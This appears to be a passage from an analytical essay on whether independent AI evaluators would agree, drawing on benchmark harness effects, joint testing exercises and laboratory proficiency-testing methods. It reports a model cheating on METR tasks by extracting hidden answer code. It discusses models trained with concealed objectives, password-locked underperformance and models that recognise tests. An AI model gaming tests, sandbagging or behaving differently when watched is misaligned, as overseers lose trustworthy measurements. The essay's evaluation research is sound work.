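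In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

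| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two commonly quoted figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are each harness's best score and come from different levels of reasoning effort. At equal effort, switching harnesses changed the score by 36 to 81 points. Changing the effort moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 in the Provider Adapter, where scores had almost no room to rise. An evaluator who used only the Provider Adapter would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters.

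ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares developers' models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. That is reasonable, and a company that plans to use Astra with those tools should care more about the second score. But readers may wrongly compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage did this, comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra's score thirteen times as high, but when both models used the Standard harness, it was eight times as high.

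OpenAI and an outside tester published different results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In July 2026 OpenAI, puzzled by the model's low scores, ran it in its own harness, which retained the model's reasoning and compacted long conversations. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the score tripled. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

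In this apparent disagreement between evaluators, the model and the benchmark were the same, but OpenAI had deliberately changed two settings and said which ones. It had an obvious interest in a higher score, yet ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation, because ARC Prize made a similar change itself and also saw a large rise. By Astra's launch there was no dispute about the measurement, as the 99.9 per cent on OpenAI's launch page matches the figure ARC Prize obtained with the Provider Adapter.

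### Three ways to count cheating

METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

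When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

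| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much partly because the horizon can lie far beyond the longest tasks in the test. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If $t$ is the time a person needs for a task and $h$ is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

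$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration. A model that completes 55 per cent of eight-hour tasks then has a horizon of about 11 hours. If it completes 79 per cent of them, the horizon is about 73 hours, and at 89 per cent it is about 260. A rise of 34 points in the success rate on day-long tasks multiplies the horizon by more than twenty.

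None of the three rules is clearly right. Reading the answer out of hidden code does not show that a model could have done the work, so counting it as a success exaggerates the model's ability. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because a model that cheats might also have managed the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it learns most from. METR does not regard any of the figures as robust.

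As with Astra, one organisation produced all the figures from one model. They show how far two evaluators could differ if they chose different rules for cheating. Evaluators could also differ under the same rule if one detected less cheating than the other. If METR counted cheating as failure, a less watchful evaluator using the same rule would miss some of it and report a longer horizon.

### Joint tests with divided work

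The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint testing exercises, which resemble proficiency surveys but had a different purpose. The first, in November 2024, tested one open model, Llama-3.1 405B. The network described it as a way to explore questions of method more than to produce new findings about safety. The second, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), tested two open models in ten languages. The third tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

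The members mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the role of each of the ten members and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Others translated tasks, wrote new ones or marked the results. Kenya's institute moved from marking results to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model.

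The third exercise provides little evidence about whether evaluators disagree, because of how the work was divided. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that for tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests and sent the results to the other institutes for marking. One model's pass rate varied from about 33 to 57 per cent across languages, but the markers also changed with the language, so the variation could have come from the model, the translation or the markers.

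The exercise did compare human marks with those of two judge models. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the human markers, though both were stricter in Mandarin. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the pass rate, so a judge that wrongly passes 20 per cent of tasks and wrongly fails 10 per cent would disagree on 30 per cent but raise the pass rate by only 10 points. That would still be a large change, since the two models being tested averaged about 46 and 23 per cent on the human marks.

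Human marking was also an imperfect reference. Seah and colleagues describe cases where one person saw harm in a record and another did not, and some markers were readier than others to call a result unclassifiable. The better model's English pass rate is 57.1 per cent in the Canadian institute's account and 60 per cent in the French one. Differences in how unclassifiable results were handled might explain this gap of four or five tasks out of 156.

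The part of the exercise on hacking skills came closer to a survey, because the British and Australian institutes and the European Union's AI Office all ran the models. They set up the same baseline, with ten attempts at each task, and then each varied different settings. The baseline runs could have shown whether three evaluators with the same instructions get the same scores. But the published statistical model has no term for which evaluator did the run. It estimates the effects of the token limit (how much text the AI model may process), tools, prompts, temperature and choice of AI model.

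Most of those settings made little difference, which qualifies the ARC-AGI-3 results. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Changing the prompts or removing one tool had no significant effect. The exception was temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on a set of 79 tasks fell by about 39 per cent. The report's summary attributes this sensitivity to the other model, apparently by mistake.

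The harness changes that made little difference were also small. A model that lost its tool for running Python could usually run the same program from the command line, whereas ARC Prize's second harness let Astra keep its earlier reasoning. Neither case shows how much harnesses matter in general.

Shared materials can also hide errors, as they did in hospital surveys. The instructions for one task named a file `encrypt.txt` when it was actually called `encrypt.py`, and the mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any evaluator that used the same instructions would probably have scored the model too low, and comparing evaluators would not have revealed the error. The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, has since issued a best-practice document for automated evaluations (NAAIMES 2026). Common procedures may bring evaluators' results closer together, but they will not correct a fault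 in the tasks.

### Singapore and South Korea

In Baek and colleagues' comparison, two institutes carried out much the same tests. Each ran three models through twelve office, customer-service and personal tasks, ten times per task. In one task, the model had to arrange a meeting with another company and send out a summary of the previous meeting. The notes mentioned that the model's employer might sue the other company, and the model had to leave this out of its messages to outsiders. Each task had separate yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety.

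The institutes used the same models, scenarios, criteria and judge model, but built the rest separately. Singapore used its own software, with tools that imitated real services or ran locally. Korea used a system based on Inspect, an existing evaluation framework, with some live services. In both versions, a language model played the user. The tested model conversed with it directly in Singapore's version but had to call it as a tool in Korea's. The table gives the percentage of runs that met every criterion of each kind.

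| Scenarios by | Model | Fully correct: Singapore | Fully correct: Korea | Fully safe: Singapore | Fully safe: Korea | Both: Singapore | Both: Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 38 | 42 | 52 | 57 | 17 | 15 |
| Singapore | B | 58 | 35 | 100 | 98 | 58 | 35 |
| Singapore | C | 50 | 43 | 55 | 47 | 23 | 27 |
| Korea | A | 71 | 70 | 46 | 40 | 21 | 20 |
| Korea | B | 75 | 67 | 60 | 53 | 36 | 32 |
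| Korea | C | 65 | 50 | 37 | 38 | 19 | 18 |

The institutes' safety results never differed by more than 8 points. Each percentage comes from 50 to 60 runs, so when the rates are near 50%, the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 9 points from chance alone. Both institutes also found Model B the safest on both sets of scenarios. There is no sign of a real difference between the institutes, though the samples are too small to rule out one of 10 points.

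The large gap is on Singapore's scenarios, where Model B was fully correct in 58 per cent of Singapore's runs and 35 per cent of Korea's. Chance would produce a gap that wide in about one comparison in a hundred. The table contains several comparisons, so chance remains possible, but a real effect of the separate software seems more likely. Nearly all of Model B's runs were safe in both places, so the institutes disagreed about its competence but not its handling of secrets.

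Some of the other differences come from how unfinished runs were counted. Singapore left out 17 runs of Korea's scenarios that did not finish within its limit, while Korea left out none for that reason. If Singapore had counted its unfinished runs as failures, its figures for runs both correct and safe would have been 20, 33 and 17 per cent for Models A, B and C, compared with Korea's 20, 32 and 18. The 15-point gap in Model C's fully correct runs would have shrunk to 7 points.

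Singapore and Korea still disagreed about which model was best. On Korea's scenarios, Singapore found that Model B met the largest share of individual correctness criteria (93.5 per cent), while Korea found that Model A did (90.2 per cent). The results also contain a clerical error of a kind that the early hospital surveys would have caught. They list Model A as meeting 80.0 per cent of the safety criteria when Singapore ran Singapore's own scenarios, but the counts beside that figure, 242 out of 284, give 85.2 per cent.

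Baek and colleagues conclude that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built software. Their figures support a milder conclusion, since only one of the six gaps in the last pair of columns exceeds 5 points. However, the institutes designed the scenarios together and used the same judge. A third evaluator with its own judge would probably have differed more, given how often judges and people disagreed in the network's exercise. Two participants are also too few to show how much evaluators vary in general.

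### Different tests, and a planted answer

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and in August both published accounts under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its own tests and compared the other's models with its own. Some models therefore have results from both companies, but because the tests differed, nobody can calculate how far the companies disagreed.

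The exercise showed how much a scoring rule can matter. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. Penalising only wrong answers favours the Claude models, but they may lose that advantage if right answers earn points.

Another experiment in 2025 had something close to an assigned value. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have an objective they chose and concealed. They taught it about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It learned to do whatever it expected reward models to rate highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Four teams then had up to three days to find out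 what was wrong with the model, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it.

The three teams that found the objective had access to the model's weights and training data. Between them, they examined its internal workings, searched the data and probed its behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model requests and read its answers, did not find the objective.

The result suggests that access matters, but one failure is weak evidence. If access made no difference and one of the four teams had to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The three successes are more informative about disagreement, because teams with similar access reached the same correct answer by partly different routes. Outside evaluators seldom have as much access as those three teams. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning as well as its answers,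 but it does not list the weights or training data among what OpenAI provided.

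## What would a first survey of AI evaluators need to show?

A first survey would match the findings of the early hospital surveys if it showed that competent AI evaluators, testing the same model independently, got results on opposite sides of a decision threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. If one evaluator reports 40 per cent and another reports 58, whether the model gets the safeguards depends on which evaluator the developer hired. If they report 10 and 28 per cent, the gap is just as wide, but the model doesn't require the safeguards under either result.

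The participants should be organisations whose reports governments or developers already use. If beginners disagreed, that would show only that beginners make mistakes.

The disagreement must also come from the evaluators and not from the model. A model can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, so one evaluator that ran the tests twice could get results on both sides of the threshold. Results would have to differ clearly more between evaluators than between repeated runs by the same evaluator. If they didn't, and evaluators nearly always reached the same conclusion about models a few points from the threshold, the survey would be good evidence that AI evaluation does not have the hospitals' problem.

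### How often would two evaluators disagree?

Suppose that a model's true score is 45 per cent and the threshold is 50. For the moment, "true score" means the average that a very large number of competent evaluators would report. Evaluators differ around it with a standard deviation $\sigma_L$ of 10 points, and one evaluator's repeated runs have a standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of 4. Chance alone would produce about that much scatter in a run of 150 tasks if the model were equally likely to succeed at each. All these figures are invented. If both kinds of variation follow a normal curve, the chance that one evaluator wrongly reports a score above the threshold is

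$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{50 - 45}{\sqrt{10^2 + 4^2}}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.46) \approx 0.32$$

Two evaluators disagree when one is above the threshold and the other is below it. The probability of this is $2P(1-P)$, or 44 per cent. The table also gives this probability for evaluators who differ less.

| Standard deviation between evaluators | Runs each evaluator averages | One evaluator reports above 50% | Two evaluators disagree |
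|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 32% | 44% |
| 10 points | 4 | 31% | 43% |
| 2 points | 1 | 13% | 23% |
| 2 points | 4 | 4% | 7% |
| None | 1 | 11% | 19% |
| None | 4 | 0.6% | 1% |

As with the hospital laboratories' biases, averaging repeated runs hardly reduces disagreement when evaluators differ by 10 points. Even with no systematic difference between them, two evaluators would disagree about one time in five on single runs, but almost never on averages of four. If a survey collected only one result from each evaluator, the model's randomness could therefore look like a fault in the evaluators.

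Testing the same model could also provide clear evidence that there is no problem. If twelve evaluators each averaged four runs, the chance that all twelve would correctly report a score below 50 per cent is about 62 per cent when the standard deviation between evaluators is 2 points, and about 1 per cent when it is 10. Agreement about a model far from the threshold would be much weaker evidence. If the true score were 30 per cent, two evaluators using single runs would disagree about whether the model was below the threshold only 6 per cent of the time, even with the larger standard deviation. An organiser should therefore use pilot runs to find tasks on which the model scores close to the threshold.

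### Three kinds of specimen

No single specimen can test everything an evaluator does. An organiser could use three, each with its own kind of assigned value.

| Specimen | What it tests | Assigned value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transcripts of a model's work | Scoring | Labels that experts have checked | Experts may disagree about the labels |
| Frozen model with fixed tasks | Harness and elicitation | A reference result for a stated harness | The right score depends on the method |
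| Model with a planted property | A whole evaluation | The property that the organiser put there | It may not resemble properties that arise by accident |

### Marking the same transcripts

Transcripts are the cheapest specimens and the easiest to copy. Every evaluator scores the same record of what a model did, so random variation between the model's runs cannot explain differences in their scores.

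Researchers have already compared automatic scoring methods in this way, though not organisations. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applies four methods to the same 2,160 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and finds that their verdicts differ. The methods include the benchmark's own scoring rule and a language-model judge, which practitioners use interchangeably. The paper also cites a study by Advani of 9,876 runs from the same benchmark, in which judges were poor at spotting failures. Given one failed and one successful run, a judge would have rated the failed run worse at most 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

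The choice of judge can greatly affect the results. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build web applications, had three people and four model judges mark the same steps. The people agreed with one another on 89 to 94 per cent of the steps. Three of the judges agreed with the people on about 85 per cent, but the fourth, GPT-5.2, agreed on only 36 per cent. If each step could only pass or fail, random marking would have agreed about half the time. A figure well below that suggests a consistent fault, such as a judge that failed most of the steps people passed, or a mistake in how it was set up. GPT-5.2 cost 9 cents per workflow (a sequence of steps used to test an application), compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an evaluator short of money would have had a reason to choose it.

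An evaluator could check its model judge carefully on one set of cases and still be badly wrong on the next. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compares eight model judges with physicians on five sets of medical cases. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the commercial judges on three of the sets. But on a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with the physicians only 28 to 30 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them 68 per cent of the time.

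The physicians agreed on only 67 per cent of those diagnostic cases, compared with 95 per cent of a set about managing patients, so the assigned value is weaker for the diagnostic cases. An organiser should use transcripts on which experts independently reached the same verdict, and keep the disputed ones for a separate exercise, since evaluators will meet such cases in real work.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) is more reassuring. It tests whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, and it used four judges to score twenty models. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.72 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each judge also ranked the models in nearly the same order. Similar rankings are enough for finding the best model, but not for applying a threshold, because a judge that scores every model 10 points lower leaves the ranking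 unchanged and moves some models below the threshold.

High agreement with the correct labels is not enough either. If a model truly succeeds at a share $p$ of its tasks, and a judge passes a share $s$ of the successes and wrongly passes a share $f$ of the failures, the reported score is

$$\text{reported score} = ps + (1-p)f$$

The two judges below are invented.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
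|---|---|---|
| Successes it passes ($s$) | 95% | 80% |
| Failures it wrongly passes ($f$) | 20% | 7.5% |
| Agreement with the correct labels | 87% | 87% |
| Reported score when the true score is 45% | 54% | 40% |

Both judges agree with the correct labels about as often as the good judges in *Vibe Code Bench* agreed with people, but they put the model on opposite sides of a 50 per cent threshold. A survey should report wrongly passed failures and wrongly failed successes separately, because a single agreement rate would make these two judges look the same.

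### Running the same model

Scoring transcripts does not test evaluators' harnesses or elicitation, where they probably differ most. To test these, the organiser gives every evaluator the same frozen model and tasks, and each runs the model with its own harness and elicitation.

An assigned value is hard to set for a model's score, because the score depends on how the evaluator runs the model. Chemists have a similar problem with substances that have no exact chemical definition. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the Proficiency Testing of (Chemical) Analytical Laboratories* (Thompson and Wood, 1993) gives the example of fat in food. "Fat" is whatever a particular extraction method removes, so the correct result is the one obtained by carrying out that method properly. Laboratories that use different methods can all work faultlessly and still disagree. The protocol gives an organiser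 three options: prescribe one method, set a separate assigned value for each method, or warn participants that their method may differ from the reference.

A survey of AI evaluators could first prescribe a harness and then let the evaluators use their own. Two or three expert groups could run the model many times in the prescribed harness beforehand to supply the assigned value. If the evaluators matched that value but disagreed when they used their own harnesses, the organiser would know that the harnesses and elicitation caused the disagreement. If they also disagreed when they used the prescribed harness, the instructions probably left something out.

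To separate the effect of scoring from that of running the evaluation, the organiser could also collect every evaluator's transcripts and score them all with one trusted method. Suppose the standard deviation between evaluators is 10 points on their own scores and 8 on the organiser's. If the two effects are independent, scoring accounts for $1 - 8^2/10^2$, or 36 per cent, of the variance.

Chemists who run a proficiency survey must check that the portions they send out are alike. Thompson and Wood suggest that the standard deviation between portions should be less than 0.3 times the target standard deviation for laboratories' results. At that limit, uneven portions increase the total standard deviation by only about 4 per cent, since $\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}$ is 1.04. In a survey of AI evaluators, the organiser can confirm that each evaluator's copy of the model is identical if its weights are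 public. If the evaluators must reach the model through a developer's server, the organiser should run a few hundred reference tasks before, during and after the survey to see whether the developer has changed the model.

### Finding a planted property

A property planted in a model is the closest equivalent to a weighed amount of glucose. The organiser trains the model to have a hidden objective, as Marks and colleagues did, and asks the evaluators what is wrong with it.

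Every evaluator should also receive unaltered models. Otherwise an evaluator that reported a hidden objective in every model would get a perfect score. If an evaluator received six models and guessed at random whether each was altered, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all right. More models would lower that chance, but Marks and colleagues allowed their teams up to three days for one model, so six could take eighteen days. The organiser should give all evaluators the same access to the models' weights and training data, so that unequal access cannot explain differences in their results.

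Thompson and Wood's warnings about specimens with a known amount of an added substance also apply to models with planted faults. The starting material must not already contain the substance, but a model may have faults before anyone plants one. An evaluator who finds one of these is right, even though it isn't on the organiser's answer sheet. An added substance may also be more loosely bound than the natural one, and so easier to extract. Similarly, a deliberately trained objective may leave clearer traces than one that arose by accident during ordinary training. Finding a planted fault would be only weak evidence that an evaluator can find natural ones, but missing it would be a serious warning if planted faults are generally easier to find.

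An organiser could test elicitation the same way, by training a capable model to do badly on certain tasks unless the request contains a password. The model's score with the password is roughly what a good evaluator should be able to elicit without it. If the model scores 60 per cent with the password and an evaluator reports 35 per cent, the evaluator has missed much of the model's ability.

### Rules for the exercise

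The evaluators would have to work separately. Thompson and Wood require the organiser to keep the assigned value secret until all the results are in, and suggest sending alternative specimens in the same round to discourage collusion. An organiser could easily prepare several equivalent sets of transcripts. Changing the tasks for the frozen model is riskier, because one set might be harder than another.

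Each evaluator should report every run as well as its final figure. Thompson and Wood warn that a laboratory can make its results look better than usual by averaging several measurements for the survey when it normally makes only one. An AI evaluator could do the same by running the model ten times for the survey and once for an ordinary client. The organiser should ask each evaluator to produce the final figure by its usual procedure, and should use the separate runs only to estimate how much results vary within one evaluator.

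An easy and a hard set of tasks would help identify the cause of a low score. A judge that is too strict would probably lower the scores on both sets, while a token limit that is too low would mainly lower the score on the hard set, where the model needs more tokens.

The evaluators should also record the model version, prompts, tools, token limit, number of attempts and judge they used, and how they treated cheating and unfinished runs. These choices have already produced large differences in published results. Without a record of them, the organiser could measure how much evaluators disagreed but couldn't explain why.

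The organiser must fix the decision threshold before seeing any results. Some threshold lies between any two different scores, so an organiser who chose it afterwards could always make a difference in scores look like a disagreement about the decision. Ideally, the threshold would be one that a developer or government already uses.

Reports should identify the evaluators by code, as Thompson and Wood require for laboratories. A bad first result could do an evaluator much harm, so a survey that named participants would probably attract only the confident ones. But if there were only a dozen participants, a description of an unusual harness could still reveal whose it was. The organiser could publish the methods in broad groups and tell each evaluator privately which details made its results differ.

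Finally, the organiser and the participants should agree in writing, before the survey, to publish the results by a stated date, whatever they are. The College of American Pathologists decided whether to publish its 1949 results after seeing them, and withheld them. This agreement is most useful if someone outside the field holds the data and can publish without asking permission.

### Z-scores

Organisers of proficiency surveys commonly use a z-score to put results for different substances on one scale. Two international standards cover the work: ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for organisations that run surveys, and ISO 13528 describes the statistics. In Thompson and Wood's simple version, a laboratory that reports $x$ when the assigned value is $\hat{X}$ gets

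$$z = \frac{x - \hat{X}}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is a target standard deviation. Whitehead's variance index uses the same idea, but ignores the sign and multiplies by an arbitrary factor. If the assigned value and target are right and errors follow a normal curve, about 5 per cent of scores will be further from zero than 2, and about 0.3 per cent further than 3. Organisers who classify results therefore usually call scores within 2 satisfactory, those between 2 and 3 questionable, and those beyond 3 unsatisfactory. Thompson and Wood themselves advise against such classes, and against ranking laboratories, because both throw away information and invite misreading.

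The choice of $\sigma$ can decide the outcome. An organiser may calculate it from the participants' results, or set it in advance according to how precise a result has to be for its purpose. Thompson and Wood think setting it in advance is best where possible. If people who apply the 50 per cent threshold needed evaluators to be within 5 points of the assigned value 95 per cent of the time, $\sigma$ would be about 2.5 points. The evaluators in the worked example have a standard deviation of 10.8 points on single runs.

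| Reported score, when the assigned value is 45% | z if $\sigma$ is the participants' 10.8 | z if $\sigma$ is the required 2.5 | Correct side of the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | −0.6 | −2.8 | Yes |
| 47% | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 52% | 0.6 | 2.8 | No |
| 58% | 1.2 | 5.2 | No |

If z-scores are calculated with the participants' own standard deviation, all four evaluators are satisfactory, though two of them reached the wrong conclusion. The worse the evaluators are as a group, the easier it is to pass. A fixed target avoids this but doesn't directly measure wrong decisions, since results of 38 and 52 per cent are equally far from the assigned value and only one leads to the wrong conclusion. A first survey should publish the z-scores and the number of wrong conclusions separately.

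### Does a survey need a true value?

A survey can be useful even if an AI model has no true score. Evaluators who disagree could then all be right, so not every difference should be called an error. But transcripts and planted properties have assigned values that do not depend on a harness. Even without an assigned value, two reports that a reader would take as answers to the same question should not give opposite advice. If one evaluator says that a model needs extra safeguards and another says it does not, either one of them is wrong or they tested different things, and the reader needs to know which.

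Consensus is a harder problem. Suppose eleven evaluators report about 45 per cent, and the twelfth reports 70 because it found a way to let the model keep its earlier reasoning. The twelfth evaluator would get the worst score if results were judged against the average, even though it did the best work. Thompson and Wood list widespread use of a faulty method as one of the drawbacks of consensus in chemistry, and say it is not rare when laboratories measure traces of a substance. It could be common in AI evaluation, because elicitation mistakes mostly make a model look less capable than it is.

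But a lenient judge or undetected cheating would also raise a score, so the organiser should check the highest one before accepting it. The organiser should ask the highest scorer for its harness and transcripts, have an independent group mark the transcripts, and have two other evaluators repeat the runs. If these checks confirm the score, it becomes the best available estimate of what the model can do, and the other eleven evaluators have underestimated it. If they don't, the twelfth evaluator has made a mistake in scoring. Someone deciding on safeguards should give the reproduced score more weight than the average, because a malicious user needs only one harness that works.

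### Too few evaluators

Pennsylvania had 59 participants, while a first survey of AI evaluators might struggle to find twelve. With so few, the survey could measure the standard deviation between evaluators only roughly. If $s$ is the standard deviation of $N$ evaluators' results, and these follow a normal curve, the 95 per cent interval runs from

$$s\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad \text{to} \quad s\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

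where the two values of $\chi^2$ come from the chi-squared distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom.

| Evaluators | Interval as a multiple of the estimate | Interval if the estimate is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 to 3.7 | 6 to 37 |
| 12 | 0.7 to 1.7 | 7 to 17 |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 8 to 13 |
| 59 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 8 to 12 |

Twelve evaluators would be enough to establish that a large difference existed. Even the lower limit of 7 points is well above the 4 points by which one evaluator's runs vary in the example, and the 2 points left after averaging four runs. Twelve would not be enough to tell whether the problem was serious or very serious. Their average also would not settle which side of the threshold the model was on, because it would have a standard error of about 3 points. The average of twelve single runs would therefore be above 50 per cent about one time in twenty.

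Having only twelve evaluators matters less if nobody uses reports from any others. The survey would then be a census, so nobody would need to estimate how much a larger population of evaluators disagreed. Repeated runs would show quite accurately how much the twelve differed.

Cost could reduce the number further. According to a news report reproduced in the California State Senate's *In The News*, METR's investigation of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Twelve evaluations on that scale would cost $4.8 million in credits alone, although a typical evaluation is much smaller than an investigation of an attack. Marking transcripts is far cheaper. If each transcript cost $1.48 to mark, as each workflow did with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Vibe Code Bench*, 500 transcripts would cost $740 per evaluator. An organiser might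 sensibly start with transcript marking, although it would not provide any information about harnesses. A survey that depended on a developer's credits would also need a contract that gave the developer no say over publication.

### Changing models and models that recognise tests

By the time the organiser published the results, developers would probably have released better models. The survey would be a poor guide to those models, but it is meant to assess the evaluators, who will test the next model with much the same judges and habits. The results would still go out of date as evaluators changed their methods. Thompson and Wood recommend a survey at least every four months in most cases, partly because faults take longer to correct when surveys are further apart. Planted models take too long to prepare for such frequent surveys, but an organiser could send out new transcripts every three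 months.

A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. If it did so equally in every evaluator's harness, the evaluators would agree but all be wrong about its behaviour in normal use. The survey would miss this, just as a hospital survey misses an error that every laboratory shares. If one harness looked more artificial than another, the evaluators would disagree, and the survey would have found a real fault. The organiser could check for this cause by counting how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning in each evaluator's transcripts. The count would miss some cases, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

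Like hospital technicians, evaluators might take more care with a survey than with routine work. Disguising a survey model as routine work would be hard, because an evaluator usually knows which developer supplied a model and why.

### Who would use the results

California could use the results of such a survey immediately. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, which CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes as a way to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said that industry could not "simply grade its own homework". Using outside auditors removes one source of bias, but it does not ensure that two auditors would reach the same result.

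Bauer-Kahan's law creates a public registry of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering, and auditors may not have interests that would impair their objectivity. A covered audit examines the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not involve testing a model. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists what an auditor must file, including its certifications and a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. The audit report must describe its scope, results and limitations. Neither summary mentions a requirement for an auditor to show that another auditor would reach the same conclusion.

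The companion law covers the testing of models more directly. It creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must consider an applicant's methods of assessing risk, technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence. The applicant must also name the benchmarks and metrics it proposes to use, but agreement with other evaluators is not among the criteria. An organisation may take payment from the company it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result.

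The agency could require evaluators to take part in a survey, because the law sets only minimum criteria. The law also tells the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability", and to set up working groups of AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. A survey requirement would fit that wording well. California has begun much as Medicare did in 1966, by checking who does the testing before checking the results.

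There is little time to run a survey before the agency settles its first criteria. The law gave it until January 2028, but California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline for verification organisations to 1 May 2027. The registry is due by 1 December 2027, though Mondaq also gives 1 May in one place, apparently by mistake. A survey of transcripts might be possible by May, but one with planted models probably would not be. The law requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, so later results could still affect them.

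Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. But if someone sues over harm from a model, a court may take an audit into account, so a developer has a reason to want a favourable one. Suppose a model's true score is 55 per cent, above the threshold of 50 for extra safeguards, and evaluators vary as in the worked example. Each evaluator then has a 32 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a score below the threshold. A developer who hired three evaluators would have a 69 per cent chance of getting at least one such report, and could show the court only the most favourable. The rules on conflicts of interest would not prevent this, since all three evaluators could be honest. A survey would help the court judge how much weight to give a single favourable report.

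Disagreement would matter more if outside testing became compulsory. On 18 November 2026 California Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also proposes that the state be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. These recommendations are not law. Illinois's SB 315 and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also involve outside auditors, so the choice of auditor could affect what a developer has to do in other places as well as California.

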